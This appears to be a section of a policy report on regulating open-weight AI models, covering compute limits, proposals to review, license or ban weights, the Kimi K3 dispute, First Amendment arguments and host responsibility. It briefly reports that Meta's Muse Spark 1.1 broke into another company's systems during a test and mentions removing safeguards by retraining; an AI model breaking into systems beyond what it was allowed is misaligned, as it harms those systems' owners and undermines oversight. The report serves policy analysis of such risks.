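Stable Diffusion's 3.44-gigabyte file fits on a cheap USB stick, and an ordinary gaming computer can run it. Shops sell such computers to millions of people who want them for innocent reasons. A government would have to restrict consumer graphics cards to stop people from running the model, and the cards people already own would still work. Engineers have proposed chips that can verify what software they are running, but these would take years to replace existing hardware, and using them to police home computers would require monitoring everyone.

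Small models also improve. Developers can train one on a larger model's answers, or compress a large model so that it needs less memory. A model that requires rented servers today may therefore have a successor with similar skills that runs on a home computer. Compute controls can delay this for the most dangerous abilities, which helps if defenders use the time.

### Proposals to review, license or ban weights

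The argument over restricting open weights intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models in independent tests. The White House accused Moonshot of building it by copying answers from Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

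Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with a letter opposing broad limits on open models. According to *open weights* (Masnick, 2026), OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic didn't sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

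MacCarthy argues for compulsory safety reviews instead of a general ban. He writes that the administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open weights, which he thinks makes no sense. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks publishing the weights shouldn't excuse Meta from checking that the new version won't do the same. He would prohibit any model that failed its review and require all models, including those from foreign developers, to pass before entering the American market.

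MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He says people can also remove safeguards from closed models by retraining them, yet nobody concludes that closed models need no safeguards. The comparison is only partly fair, because the host of a closed model can refuse a retraining request or close the customer's account. A review can still be useful if it tests an altered version of the model as well as the one the developer intends to publish.

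Licensing would go further, because a developer would need permission before every covered release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests borrowing from how American agencies approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Those agencies can inspect the product or plant again later and order changes. A regulator that licensed open weights could not correct a mistaken approval after the release.

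Other critics want better evidence before any restriction. Farahany, a law professor, describes a proposal by a scholar named Ho to record actual harms in a reporting system like the one for side effects of medicines. Legislators could learn more from such reports than from speculation, but the system would miss many harms from self-run models because victims often can't tell what software a criminal used. It would also be risky to wait for reports of harm from a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

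### Are weights speech?

A licensing scheme in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge, and whether weights count as speech is unsettled. Courts have protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but they have also upheld limits on what code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but let the government restrict it because of its function.

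Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, since they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. People don't read weights to learn what the developer thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

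An article in Lawfare takes the opposite position, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a good claim to be "pure speech". To restrict them, the government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing a compelling reason and limiting no more speech than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on developers' right to make editorial choices in selecting training data and designing safeguards.

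The right to receive information could matter a great deal for Chinese models, because a company in Beijing may have no First Amendment rights but its American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. A user could argue that a ban on downloading Kimi K3 is worse, because users couldn't get the model even by asking for it.

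Salib takes a middle position, arguing that a model's output isn't speech by a protected speaker but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but doesn't conclude that all are.

This middle position seems the most persuasive. A rule against publishing a model that can design a pathogen targets what the model does, and would probably survive even if weights have some protection. A rule against models that criticise the government would target ideas and should fail. Most real proposals fall between these examples, and a court would consider how closely the rule fits the danger. A limit based on tested abilities is easier to defend than one based on a developer's nationality.

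*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing scheme, because nobody knows how courts will rule. The Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge in older cases about film censorship. Similar rules would stop an agency from blocking a release by never answering. *The Once And Future Fable #5* (Zvi) quotes policy analyst Dean Ball, who called in June 2026 for good test cases on the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI.

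Other laws may block a ban before a court considers whether it is constitutional. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to that company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its free model. The president's emergency economic powers don't extend to "informational materials", an exception that courts used against parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. Sharma adds that Congress has enacted limits on Chinese models only through the government's own purchases, for example by ordering DeepSeek removed from Pentagon systems.

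### Should hosts carry most of the responsibility?

Stout would focus on companies that provide access to models, because they can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. A host can see new accounts, payment details and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. The alleged copying of Fable supports this argument, since it took place through Anthropic's service, where Anthropic was best placed to notice it.

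The argument works for misuse that passes through a host, but Stout's recommendation to "police the API" (the programming interface) would not stop someone who runs a model at home. Stricter hosts will still stop many offenders who wouldn't bother to switch to a self-run model, but they aren't enough on their own.

Opponents of restrictions on weights also argue that some users would get models elsewhere. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop legitimate companies and researchers while criminals abroad download the files anyway. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Users might also move from public hubs to private archives, where researchers could no longer count or examine the models.

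Civitai's ban had some of this effect, though it probably deterred casual users too. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous weights with gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. A copied file is much harder to seize than a gun, so the comparison works better for a ban imposed before a model's release than for one imposed afterward.
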